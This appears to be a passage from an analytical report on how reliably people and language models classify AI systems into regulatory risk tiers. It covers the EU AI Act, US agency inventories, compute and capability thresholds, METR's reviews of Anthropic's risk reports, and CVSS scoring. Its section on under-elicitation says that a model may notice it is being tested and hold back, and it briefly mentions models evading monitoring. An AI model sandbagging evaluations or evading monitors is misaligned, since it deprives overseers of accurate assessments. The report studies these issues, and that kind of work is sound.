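A company that finds these questions difficult might use a language model to answer them. A model can classify thousands of systems cheaply, and researchers can test it on many more cases than they could give to people.

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model that could look up relevant articles of the Act, classify 339 invented AI systems. The table gives the results for each class, treating that class as the "high tier" when calculating sensitivity and predictive value.

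| Class | Systems | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model did well on the two classes that matter most but poorly at separating limited-risk from minimal-risk systems. It correctly classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems and placed roughly 145 systems in the limited-risk class, about 71 of them wrongly. Most of these errors must be minimal-risk systems rated one class too high. The consequences would be fairly mild, since the limited-risk class mainly brings transparency duties. The Act does not clearly define these two classes, so Davvetas and colleagues had to write their own definitions, and some of the model's answers may have been marked wrong because they fit a different reading of the Act.

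The results for high-risk systems are probably too optimistic. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the descriptions from the relevant articles, with instructions to match a particular class, so many of them resemble the Act's wording, which real product descriptions seldom do. High-risk systems also made up a quarter of the set. If they made up a tenth, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the predictive value of a high-risk label would fall from 82% to about 59%.

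A model may also give an answer when more information is needed. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) had a large language model generate 138 uses of facial recognition and classify each one under the AI Act. Its classifications matched the human ones 90% of the time. In all 14 disagreements, the model classified the use as low-risk, while the humans thought the description contained too little information to decide.

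Errors in one direction are more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors. If some of those 14 uses turned out to be high-risk, the model would have under-classified them, and nobody would have had a reason to check them again. The appliedAI team put such cases in a separate "unclear" group. Davvetas and colleagues told their model to reply with a single word naming the risk level, which left no way to mark a case as uncertain. Adding a "needs more information" option is an obvious remedy, but someone would have to test whether the model uses it at the right times.

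Small changes in wording can also affect the answer. In a related task, *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) asked gpt-oss-120b whether a particular risk applied to a particular use of AI. In 120 of these pairs, the risk was not supposed to apply. The model wrongly answered that it did in 32 of them when the prompt stated that the risk applied, and in 55 when the prompt stated that it did not. The pairs were the same under both wordings, so at least 23 answers changed because of the wording.

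Tirupathi and colleagues describe their system, which searches the web for evidence, as much more consistent. Its overall accuracy stayed about the same when the wording changed, but its mix of errors also shifted. With the negative wording, its false alarms fell from 33 to 11 and the number of real risks it missed rose from 4 to 23, out of 200. Anyone using a model as a rater should therefore fix the exact wording of the prompt and test that version.

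The most recent results are in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), which put 110 questions about the AI Act to an older search-based model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five assistants that companies and a university had built for this kind of work. GPT-5.5 met every marking criterion on 89% of the questions when it could retrieve relevant passages. The specialised assistants ranged from 63% to 90%, so paying for one would not guarantee better answers. Only some of the questions were about risk classes, so the scores do not measure how accurately the tools classify AI systems by risk.

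The systems most often failed a tiering question about whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no", but the systems gave answers such as "not necessarily" and failed in 45 of 48 judgements. A similar question about detecting patterns in decisions had 43 failures.

"Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer to both. A system that only removes duplicate job applications can use the exemption, but one that also profiles the applicants cannot, and the question left out whether the system does any profiling. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key may partly reflect its writer's preference. When nearly every rater gives the same "wrong" answer, as with the Swiss nurses and the lung patient, the reference standard is worth checking.

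GPT-5.5, released in the second quarter of 2026, is the newest model in any of these tests. Stronger models released since then would probably make fewer mistakes about what the Act says, but it is less clear that they would do better when the description leaves out the deciding fact. The questions also reflect the law as of May 2026, before that summer's amendments.

### How US agencies label their own systems

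Laboratory tests leave out the pressures that raters face at work. US federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI systems, which give some idea of what happens when a label has consequences. Agencies mark a use as "high-impact" if it is the main basis for significant decisions or affects people's rights or safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By early February 2026, 29 agencies had published their data, listing 2,987 active uses.

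Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of them, nearly half, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centre. Across the government, summarising text and running chatbots were common among both high-impact and lower-impact uses.

This does not prove that agencies label similar systems inconsistently. A chatbot that helps a veteran reach a doctor can do more harm than one that helps staff find a form, and Veterans Affairs also runs hospitals, where many uses affect people's safety. But the department may equally be applying the definition more broadly than other agencies do. To find out, independent raters would have to classify a sample of uses from several agencies without knowing each agency's label. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use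 under Trump* does report that agencies' plans varied widely in their approach to high-impact uses.

Agencies can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a cleaned-up version of the data, lists 110 such systems. These are separate from the 445 that agencies labelled high-impact, and equal to about a quarter of that number. Like the exemption in the EU's Act, this option lets an organisation remove its own system from the high tier. Many of the 110 decisions may be sensible, but we can't judge that from the count alone.

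In April 2026, agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses of AI into line with minimum risk management practices or end them. FedScoop reported that several agencies altered their inventories around that time, and that some removed the high-impact label. An agency might have looked more closely and found that the label was wrong, or it might have wanted to avoid the extra work. Either way, the label was removed around the time that keeping it brought new requirements, and a test with volunteers and invented systems would not detect this.

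Even decisions about which systems count as AI are unreliable. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the inventories of 20 agencies for an earlier year and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Schnitzer's participants also struggled with the definition of an AI system, which comes before any question about risk. If an agency wrongly decided that a system was not AI, it would leave the system out of its inventory, and no one would classify the system's risk.

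### Who decides the right answer

In every test with a score, the answers counted as correct came from people's opinions or from a language model following people's rules. The experts involved often disagreed. Aiken considers accuracy the weaker of the experiment's two measures, partly because the experts had incomplete information about some systems and disagreed about them. In the study by Tirupathi and colleagues, three specialists who checked the system's reasoning gave the same answer only 72% of the time on average.

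Disagreement between experts limits how high a score can go. If two experts agree on about 70% of cases, a rater who matched the first expert every time would still be marked wrong on about 30% of cases when scored against the second. A score of 72% might therefore reflect a poor rater or a disputed answer key, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

The small number of systems also limits these studies more than the number of raters does. Aiken had 361 raters but tried each framework on only seven to 15 systems, and Hanif and colleagues had answers for only four. Adding a thousand raters would make the estimates for those systems more precise but would reveal little about other systems. The test sets written by language models are larger but contain fewer of the awkward, incompletely described products that companies need to classify.

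Most raters also worked from a short description and could not question the developer. Schnitzer's participants knew their systems well, but that study had no answer key. No test has yet combined real systems, raters who can gather their own facts, and an independent check of the result.

The biggest gap in these studies is that none followed the systems to see what happened, so they cannot show whether a system in a high tier is more likely to hurt someone than one in a low tier. Triage researchers can at least compare a patient's level with later outcomes. Aiken mentions a project that identified more than 100 AI systems from news reports of incidents. Its purpose was to describe those systems, and because it included only systems involved in incidents, it cannot show how many similar ones never caused trouble.

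## How reliable capability and compute thresholds are

Two people who compare the same number with a threshold have to reach the same tier, so thresholds seem to avoid the disagreements that arise with questionnaires. But the number can be wrong, and even a correct number can be a poor indicator of danger. For example, the nurse who moved the toddler up to level 2 relied on a pulse of 158, above the limit of 140. A loose sensor could have produced that reading, which would be a measurement error. The reading could also have been correct but caused by crying, in which case it would have been a poor indicator of illness.

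Compute is fairly easy to measure, but it is only loosely linked to risk, and less closely than a model's abilities, which are much harder to measure.

### Counting calculations

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and developers of such models have extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

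A developer can estimate the count before training begins. Each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about six calculations for every token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Two of these produce the model's prediction and four work out how to correct it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations

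This model is just over the EU's line and at about an eighth of the American one.

A count of training compute is useful as a first filter because it costs almost nothing and lets regulators identify which developers to watch before a model exists. An auditor can check the count against records of how many chips ran and for how long, and a developer cannot lower it by describing a hiring tool as document search software. The threshold also leaves out nearly every company, because few can afford training runs large enough to reach it.

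The main objection to compute thresholds is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years. It would then fall below both thresholds, although it would be just as capable.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated progress on well-defined tasks had become roughly twice as fast, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If capability can improve faster without compute growing faster, a fixed compute threshold will gradually stop corresponding to the same level of capability.

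Computation at the time of use weakens the link further. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before it answers, so its owner can get better answers by letting it run longer, without more training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and from training after the first, largest stage. Legislators can count the later training too, as California's do, but they cannot know in advance how long a customer will let a model run.

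The EU partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and by letting the provider of a model above it argue that the model does not. California's definition allows neither, so an efficient model that stays under 10²⁶ is outside the law's scope regardless of what it can do.

### What the companies' thresholds ask

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is meant to avoid this problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one for AI that speeds up AI research, since such a model could help build a stronger successor before anyone has worked out how to control it.

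| Company | Threshold for AI research | What scores and records can show | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI greatly speeds up the company's progress, or the company expects it to; a doubling is the yardstick | Whether test scores are rising faster than before | How much of the speed-up is due to AI, and what future models will do |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | The model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | How many coding and research tasks the model completes | Whether those successes add up to such an assistant |
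| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | AI has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Whether progress has sped up | What counts as "substantially", and which years to compare |

Someone has to decide whether test results amount to what each threshold describes, because none of these thresholds is itself a test score. The word "substantially" leaves about as much room for disagreement as "materially influences" does in the EU's rule list.

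Asking staff how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to fill the gap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its old rate. The two figures measure different things, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and calibration.

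### Tests that are too easy, and models that do less than they can

Developers often use tests to rule out a danger. If a model fails at tasks much easier than building a weapon, it almost certainly can't build one. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer rule out the danger for those models, but passing it doesn't show that they can build a weapon either.

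METR could barely measure the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). If a company had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. More runs of the same tasks would help only a little, because the test has too few long tasks.

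The opposite problem is under-elicitation, where a test fails to draw out a model's full ability. The testers may give the model too little time, leave out a tool that real users have, or write poor instructions. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and may notice tests more often, than the company believes.

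These errors mostly cause capability thresholds to under-classify models. A model can easily do worse on a test than it would when used by a determined person, but it seldom does much better unless the answers have leaked into its training text.

### One test in six

Suppose stricter safeguards apply from a score of 50. A model's true score is 55, and the test has a standard error of 5, meaning that repeated tests would typically land about 5 points from the true score. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 16% of tests would be at least one standard error too low and wrongly place the model below the threshold.

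Repeating the test helps if the developer averages the results. With four independent tests, the standard error of the average halves to 2.5. The threshold of 50 is then two standard errors below the true score, and the chance of a miss falls to about 2%. But if a developer runs three tests and relies on the lowest result, the chance that at least one falls below 50 is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%. A developer who wants to avoid the safeguards could therefore keep retesting until a result falls below 50.

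Averaging repeated tests makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for under-elicitation. If the testers leave out a tool that would raise the model's score by 5 points, the results centre on the threshold of 50 instead of on 55. Half of all single tests would then wrongly place the model below the threshold, and so would half of all averages of four or a hundred tests.

The developer could also leave a margin and apply the safeguards from a measured score of 45. A single fully elicited test would then miss the model only about 2% of the time. The margin would also cause more over-classification. A model with a true score of 45, which is below the real threshold, would have a 50% chance of triggering the safeguards, up from 16% without the margin. The better choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

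### When nobody can rule it out

Companies sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they cannot show that it hasn't. According to Webull, a brokerage that carries financial news, Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed its threshold for significantly helping people to create, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers want, from "very low" to "low". It said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

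Placing a model in the high tier when tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability is a sensible response to saturated tests, and it resembles the Australian rule that raters in doubt must choose the higher rating. But the tier can then include both models that have the ability and models whose developers have only run out of tests that could show they lack it. The second group could make up a growing share of the tier as models improve and more tests saturate. Anyone checking later whether the tiers match real risk would need to know why each model was placed there.

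Precaution also depends on the developer's judgment. Two developers with identical results could disagree about whether a danger is "ruled out", and the one that would lose more from the safeguards has an incentive to accept weaker evidence.

### A second reader for Anthropic's ratings

In 2026, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. These reviews are close to the inter-rater agreement tests done with nurses, but there are too few to calculate a kappa.

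METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a February report in which Anthropic rated the risk from its models automating research as very low. METR agreed with the rating but did not think the report adequately supported it.

The October review had a similar result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the company was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. They relied mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

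A table of tiers would show perfect agreement in both cases. But the two assessors would probably disagree about a more capable model, because the reason that reassured METR would no longer apply, while some of Anthropic's reasons still might. This is similar to the Brazilian nurses who reached the right triage level through the wrong sign or symptom.

The October reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report might therefore have been more reassured than METR was.

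### Is 1.97 less than 2?

In November, the assessors disagreed about the tier itself. Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

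METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both assessors had nearly the same number, but they differed over how to describe one so close to the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in either assessor's estimate.

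METR's own measurement shows how large that uncertainty is. It used a composite score that Anthropic builds from many benchmarks (standard tests), and compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
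| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of method. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. An analyst could therefore have reported a factor well below or well above 2 without making a mistake.

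Two careful assessors could also accept every measurement and still choose different tiers, because one might count all of a company's acceleration toward the threshold and the other only the part caused by AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, with the rest due to other causes such as hiring. If progress has doubled, one simple way to apply that guess is to credit AI with 80% of the increase, which gives a factor of 1.8. The company as a whole would then be at the threshold, while AI's own contribution would be below it.

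Most of METR's team agreed with its headline figure, that progress was about twice as fast, but the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Readers cannot judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

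METR also depended on Anthropic for information. The company could decline requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving models and making them safe. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The second nurse in Hong Kong also relied on information gathered by someone else, rating each patient after silently watching a colleague's interview. Agreement between assessors is weaker evidence of reliability when one depends on the other for information than when each gathers their own.

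On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed speed-ups.

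Using a forecast is cautious, because a clear measurement might come only after the more dangerous model exists. But it also makes the tier harder for a second assessor to check. Although METR could recalculate 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, it could not recalculate an expectation that way, and another company with the same data might honestly expect slower progress.

By contrast, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a Google DeepMind model from autumn 2026, lists both of Google's thresholds for AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. This does not show that Anthropic was ahead, because the two companies' thresholds are worded differently and Google assessed one model, while Anthropic assessed its whole research programme and its expectations.

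### Perplexity as a common yardstick

If each company measures something different, agreeing on one measurement is an attractive idea. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Researchers take the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

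loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for each token. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower loss.

Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each one until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's leaders repeated the call for limits eight days later. They want safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

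The proposal has advantages over a compute threshold. Loss falls when developers use compute more efficiently, so it would reflect efficiency gains. Loss is also a continuous measure with no pass mark, so it does not saturate as an exam does.

However, the measurement is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 119. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.70. The second model looks far more advanced, even though both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this only if the companies also used the same text, and each currently tests on its own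 private code.

Small errors would also matter a great deal. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a window 0.02 wide. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from 13 OpenAI models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. An error of 0.02 would shift the date on which a limit took effect by 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one, but in those seven weeks the model could cross the whole window. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurements may account for the shape of the curve.

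The link to risk is weaker still. Pachocki expects new abilities in that window but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," so a limit set there would not be based on a known danger.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Much of a modern model's skill at science and coding comes from that stage.

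*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces the figures Kaplan released, which illustrate this point. The last column is the composite benchmark score that METR used.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. Measuring loss more precisely would not have helped, because the mistake is in inferring capability from loss.

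Kaplan had two other objections. A developer could change a model's loss by altering how it arranges training or formats the test, without changing what the model can do. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. So the threshold might become a worse guide to risk once companies adjusted their training to it.

Pachocki and Kaplan do not seem to dispute the measurements, but they can disagree about how much to conclude from the same curve, much as Anthropic and METR did with the 1.97 figure. Their positions are closer than the exchange might suggest, because Pachocki asked for perplexity "and other measurements" from the start. Kaplan would combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

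Using several measures requires a rule for combining them. Suppose three independent tests each have a one-in-six chance of missing a model that is over the line. If crossing any one line triggers the safeguards, the tests would together miss that model only 0.4% of the time. But a model as far below all three lines as the first is above them would trigger the safeguards by mistake about 40% of the time. The 0.4% figure is also too low, because a model that holds back on one test may well hold back on the others.

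## How far the hospital evidence carries over to AI

Nobody has measured how accurately people sort real AI systems into risk tiers, so it is tempting to borrow the figures from hospitals. The argument for doing so rests on five premises:

1. Triage and AI tiering are both quick judgements from partial information.
2. The raters have similar skills and motives.
3. Someone catches the mistakes later.
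4. The outcomes become known, so raters can learn from them and researchers can check the tiers.
5. New cases resemble old ones.

If all of these premises were true, a well-written AI questionnaire should be about as accurate as a triage scale. The premises about speed and limited information hold fairly well. The others are weaker, mostly in ways that suggest AI questionnaires are less accurate than the hospital figures would imply.

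### Speed and information

The volunteers in the Delft study classified AI systems almost as quickly as nurses sort patients. Nurses have to be quick because a patient may be having a heart attack, but people classifying AI systems can take longer. A reviewer could spend a week on a hiring tool, and in that time read the supplier's documents, question the developer, try the tool on sample CVs and ask a colleague to repeat the classification.

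The nurse has the advantage of seeing the patient, whereas someone classifying an AI system often starts from the seller's description. A longer document from the same seller may leave out the same facts, so extra time should help most when the reviewer uses it to get information from other sources.

### Raters who gain from a low tier

Triage nurses are trained and sort patients every shift, while a project manager at an AI company might fill in a risk questionnaire once a year. Unlike the nurses, the manager also has a stake in the result.

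New York City's Local Law 144 leaves a similar decision to employers. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, post a summary and notify candidates. But it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human decisions, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. If two employers bought the same ranking tool, one could avoid the law's requirements by saying it gives interviews equal weight.

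For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for signs of compliance at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and candidate notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept those results private.

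Public bodies also have an incentive to classify their AI systems as low-risk, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), which covers 433 systems at 70 organisations. In slides about the audit, van Noordt (2024) reports that most systems were labelled "minimal risk" without a formal risk assessment. One organisation had given its simpler systems that label provisionally and expected to "have to reclassify some systems" once it assessed them properly.

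The Dutch and New York findings show a motive to understate risk and some hasty labels, but not how many labels are wrong. The motive can affect even honest raters. When a phrase like "substantially assists" has two reasonable readings, a rater who would benefit from one of them may find it more convincing. The resulting errors should mostly understate risk, with more high-risk systems in the low tier and fewer harmless ones in the high tier.

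### Who catches the mistakes

A patient in level 4 still sees a doctor, usually the same day, but an AI system wrongly placed in a low tier may never get the further review that would have revealed the mistake.

The New York State Comptroller audited how well New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If all 17 were real, the department had caught at most about 6% of them. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

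The department otherwise relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. It also reviewed only companies that had posted an audit, so its review would have missed any employer that posted none because it had wrongly decided the law did not apply.

An authority also can't recheck a system's tier unless it knows the system exists. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. In the Dutch audit, only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register.

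A hypothetical example shows how much later checks matter. Suppose triage nurses and AI raters both have a sensitivity of 80%, so each group misses 20 of 100 high-risk cases. If doctors catch 15 of the 20 missed patients in time, the hospital finds 95 of the 100. If an authority rechecks one in 20 low-tier AI systems and makes no mistakes, it finds one of the 20 missed systems, for a total of 81. The AI process then leaves 19 high-risk cases undetected, nearly four times as many as the hospital's five.

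### Late harms and changing systems

A hospital knows within days whether a patient died or went to intensive care, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked them near the bottom, let alone that it did so unfairly. Discrimination might become visible only after someone compares thousands of applications. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether New York's law has reduced discrimination.

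This makes accuracy hard to measure, and it probably also makes raters less accurate. A nurse who underrates a patient may see that patient rushed into intensive care before the end of the shift, while someone rating AI systems could repeat the same kind of mistake for years.

Cases also change faster in AI than in hospitals. The signs of a heart attack are much the same as they were 20 years ago, although triage scales have been revised several times. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the US government's 2025 inventory at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total. Many of these uses are familiar, such as summarising text, so experience with earlier systems still helps, but it helps less with systems whose purpose is not settled. Schnitzer and colleagues found that company staff often struggled to classify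 systems with a broad range of functions or those still in development. In the Dutch audit, 167 of the 433 systems were experimental.

Even a finished system can change tier while its software stays the same. If recruiters in New York begin to give the tool's score more weight than their interviews, the law starts to apply to it.

### A closer comparison: rating software flaws

Rating the severity of security flaws in software resembles AI tiering more closely than triage does. Analysts rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and many companies use the results to decide what to fix first. The rater, who may work for the company that made the software, reads a description of the flaw and answers eight questions, such as whether an attack requires the victim to do something. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a band from "none"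 to "critical".

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 professionals to rate four security flaws each. The participants had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years and typically spent about five minutes on a rating at work. One flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page that ran whenever someone visited. The official guidance treats visiting the page as something the victim has to do, but only 58% of the participants gave that answer, and agreement was close to zero after correcting for chance. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on whether the damage could spread beyond the faulty component, for all five flaws that the researchers examined.

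Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different band, 27 of them upwards and 24 downwards. Because each person rated two flaws, the share of people who changed at least one rating was higher, at 68%. The medical trainees in Ghana gave the same triage rating about three-quarters of the time, but they were retested after only a week.

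These results probably understate how consistent CVSS ratings usually are, because the researchers deliberately chose flaws and questions that experts had found difficult. Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi that used mostly random flaws. In that study, 62% of ratings fell in the same band as the official one, which is close to the 59.6% of answers that the Swiss nurses got right.

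Disagreement is also common outside experiments. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared ratings of 43,997 flaws by the US National Vulnerability Database and by another organisation, often the software's maker. The scores differed for 26,931 flaws (61%), although different scores can fall in the same band. Organisations were also inconsistent in their own ratings. Microsoft's, for example, varied within 75 of 159 groups of flaws that shared the same description, type of weakness and product.

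Some of these disagreements are legitimate. A company that distributes software with an extra security feature switched on may be right to rate a flaw as less severe than the original developer does. An AI tool could likewise belong in different risk tiers at two agencies if only one of them has staff check its output carefully.

Other disagreements arise because raters work from different descriptions. For a flaw in runC, a program that helps keep applications on a server separate, two organisations working from one description rated the attack as complex, while two working from another rated it as simple. Analysts who had carried out the attack themselves said that it required a high level of access. None of the four organisations had said this, so comparing their written ratings could not have revealed it.

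### What CVSS suggests about incentives and better documents

heise online's *CVSS*, a German technology news report, calls it an open secret that companies play down the flaws when they rate their own software, but adds that the US agency running the database gave its auditors no evidence of this.

Zhang and colleagues' data do not show a strong bias in either direction. They report that software makers score about 1.2 points higher than the database when the two disagree, which seems to be the opposite of the previous finding. But their statistical model measures that difference from a baseline about 1.5 points below the database. Adding the two numbers puts a software maker roughly 0.3 points below the database, and longer descriptions shrink even that gap.

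This is mildly reassuring about self-classification, but AI providers may have more to gain from a low rating. A severe CVSS score is embarrassing and may mean urgent repairs, while a high AI risk tier can bring years of legal duties. The database also used to publish its own score next to the software maker's, so anyone could compare them. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, stopped routinely scoring flaws that the submitting organisation had already rated. NIST (2026) attributes the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. A regulator that receives thousands of AI classifications could face the same pressure to accept them unchecked.

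CVSS also gives some evidence that better information improves agreement. In the statistical model, each extra word in a description was associated with about 0.2% lower odds of disagreement, or about 18% lower odds for 100 extra words. After January 2025, very short descriptions became much rarer, and the share of organisations that typically differed from the database on at least one question fell from 48% to 16%. Part of that fall may not be real, because the comparison counted a flaw as agreed if the database had not scored it, and the database had a growing backlog at the time.

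In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, only about a quarter of the professionals consulted the official CVSS documents while rating, and around 30% had never opened them. Those who consulted them gave more correct answers. Years of experience made no difference, although an earlier study found that they did.

Raters did much better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents. Eight people answered 21 questions about each threat, and a formula converted their answers into a severity band. They reproduced the original rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%), a figure not corrected for chance agreement. All eight had first worked through two practice examples, which would take little effort to try with an AI risk questionnaire.

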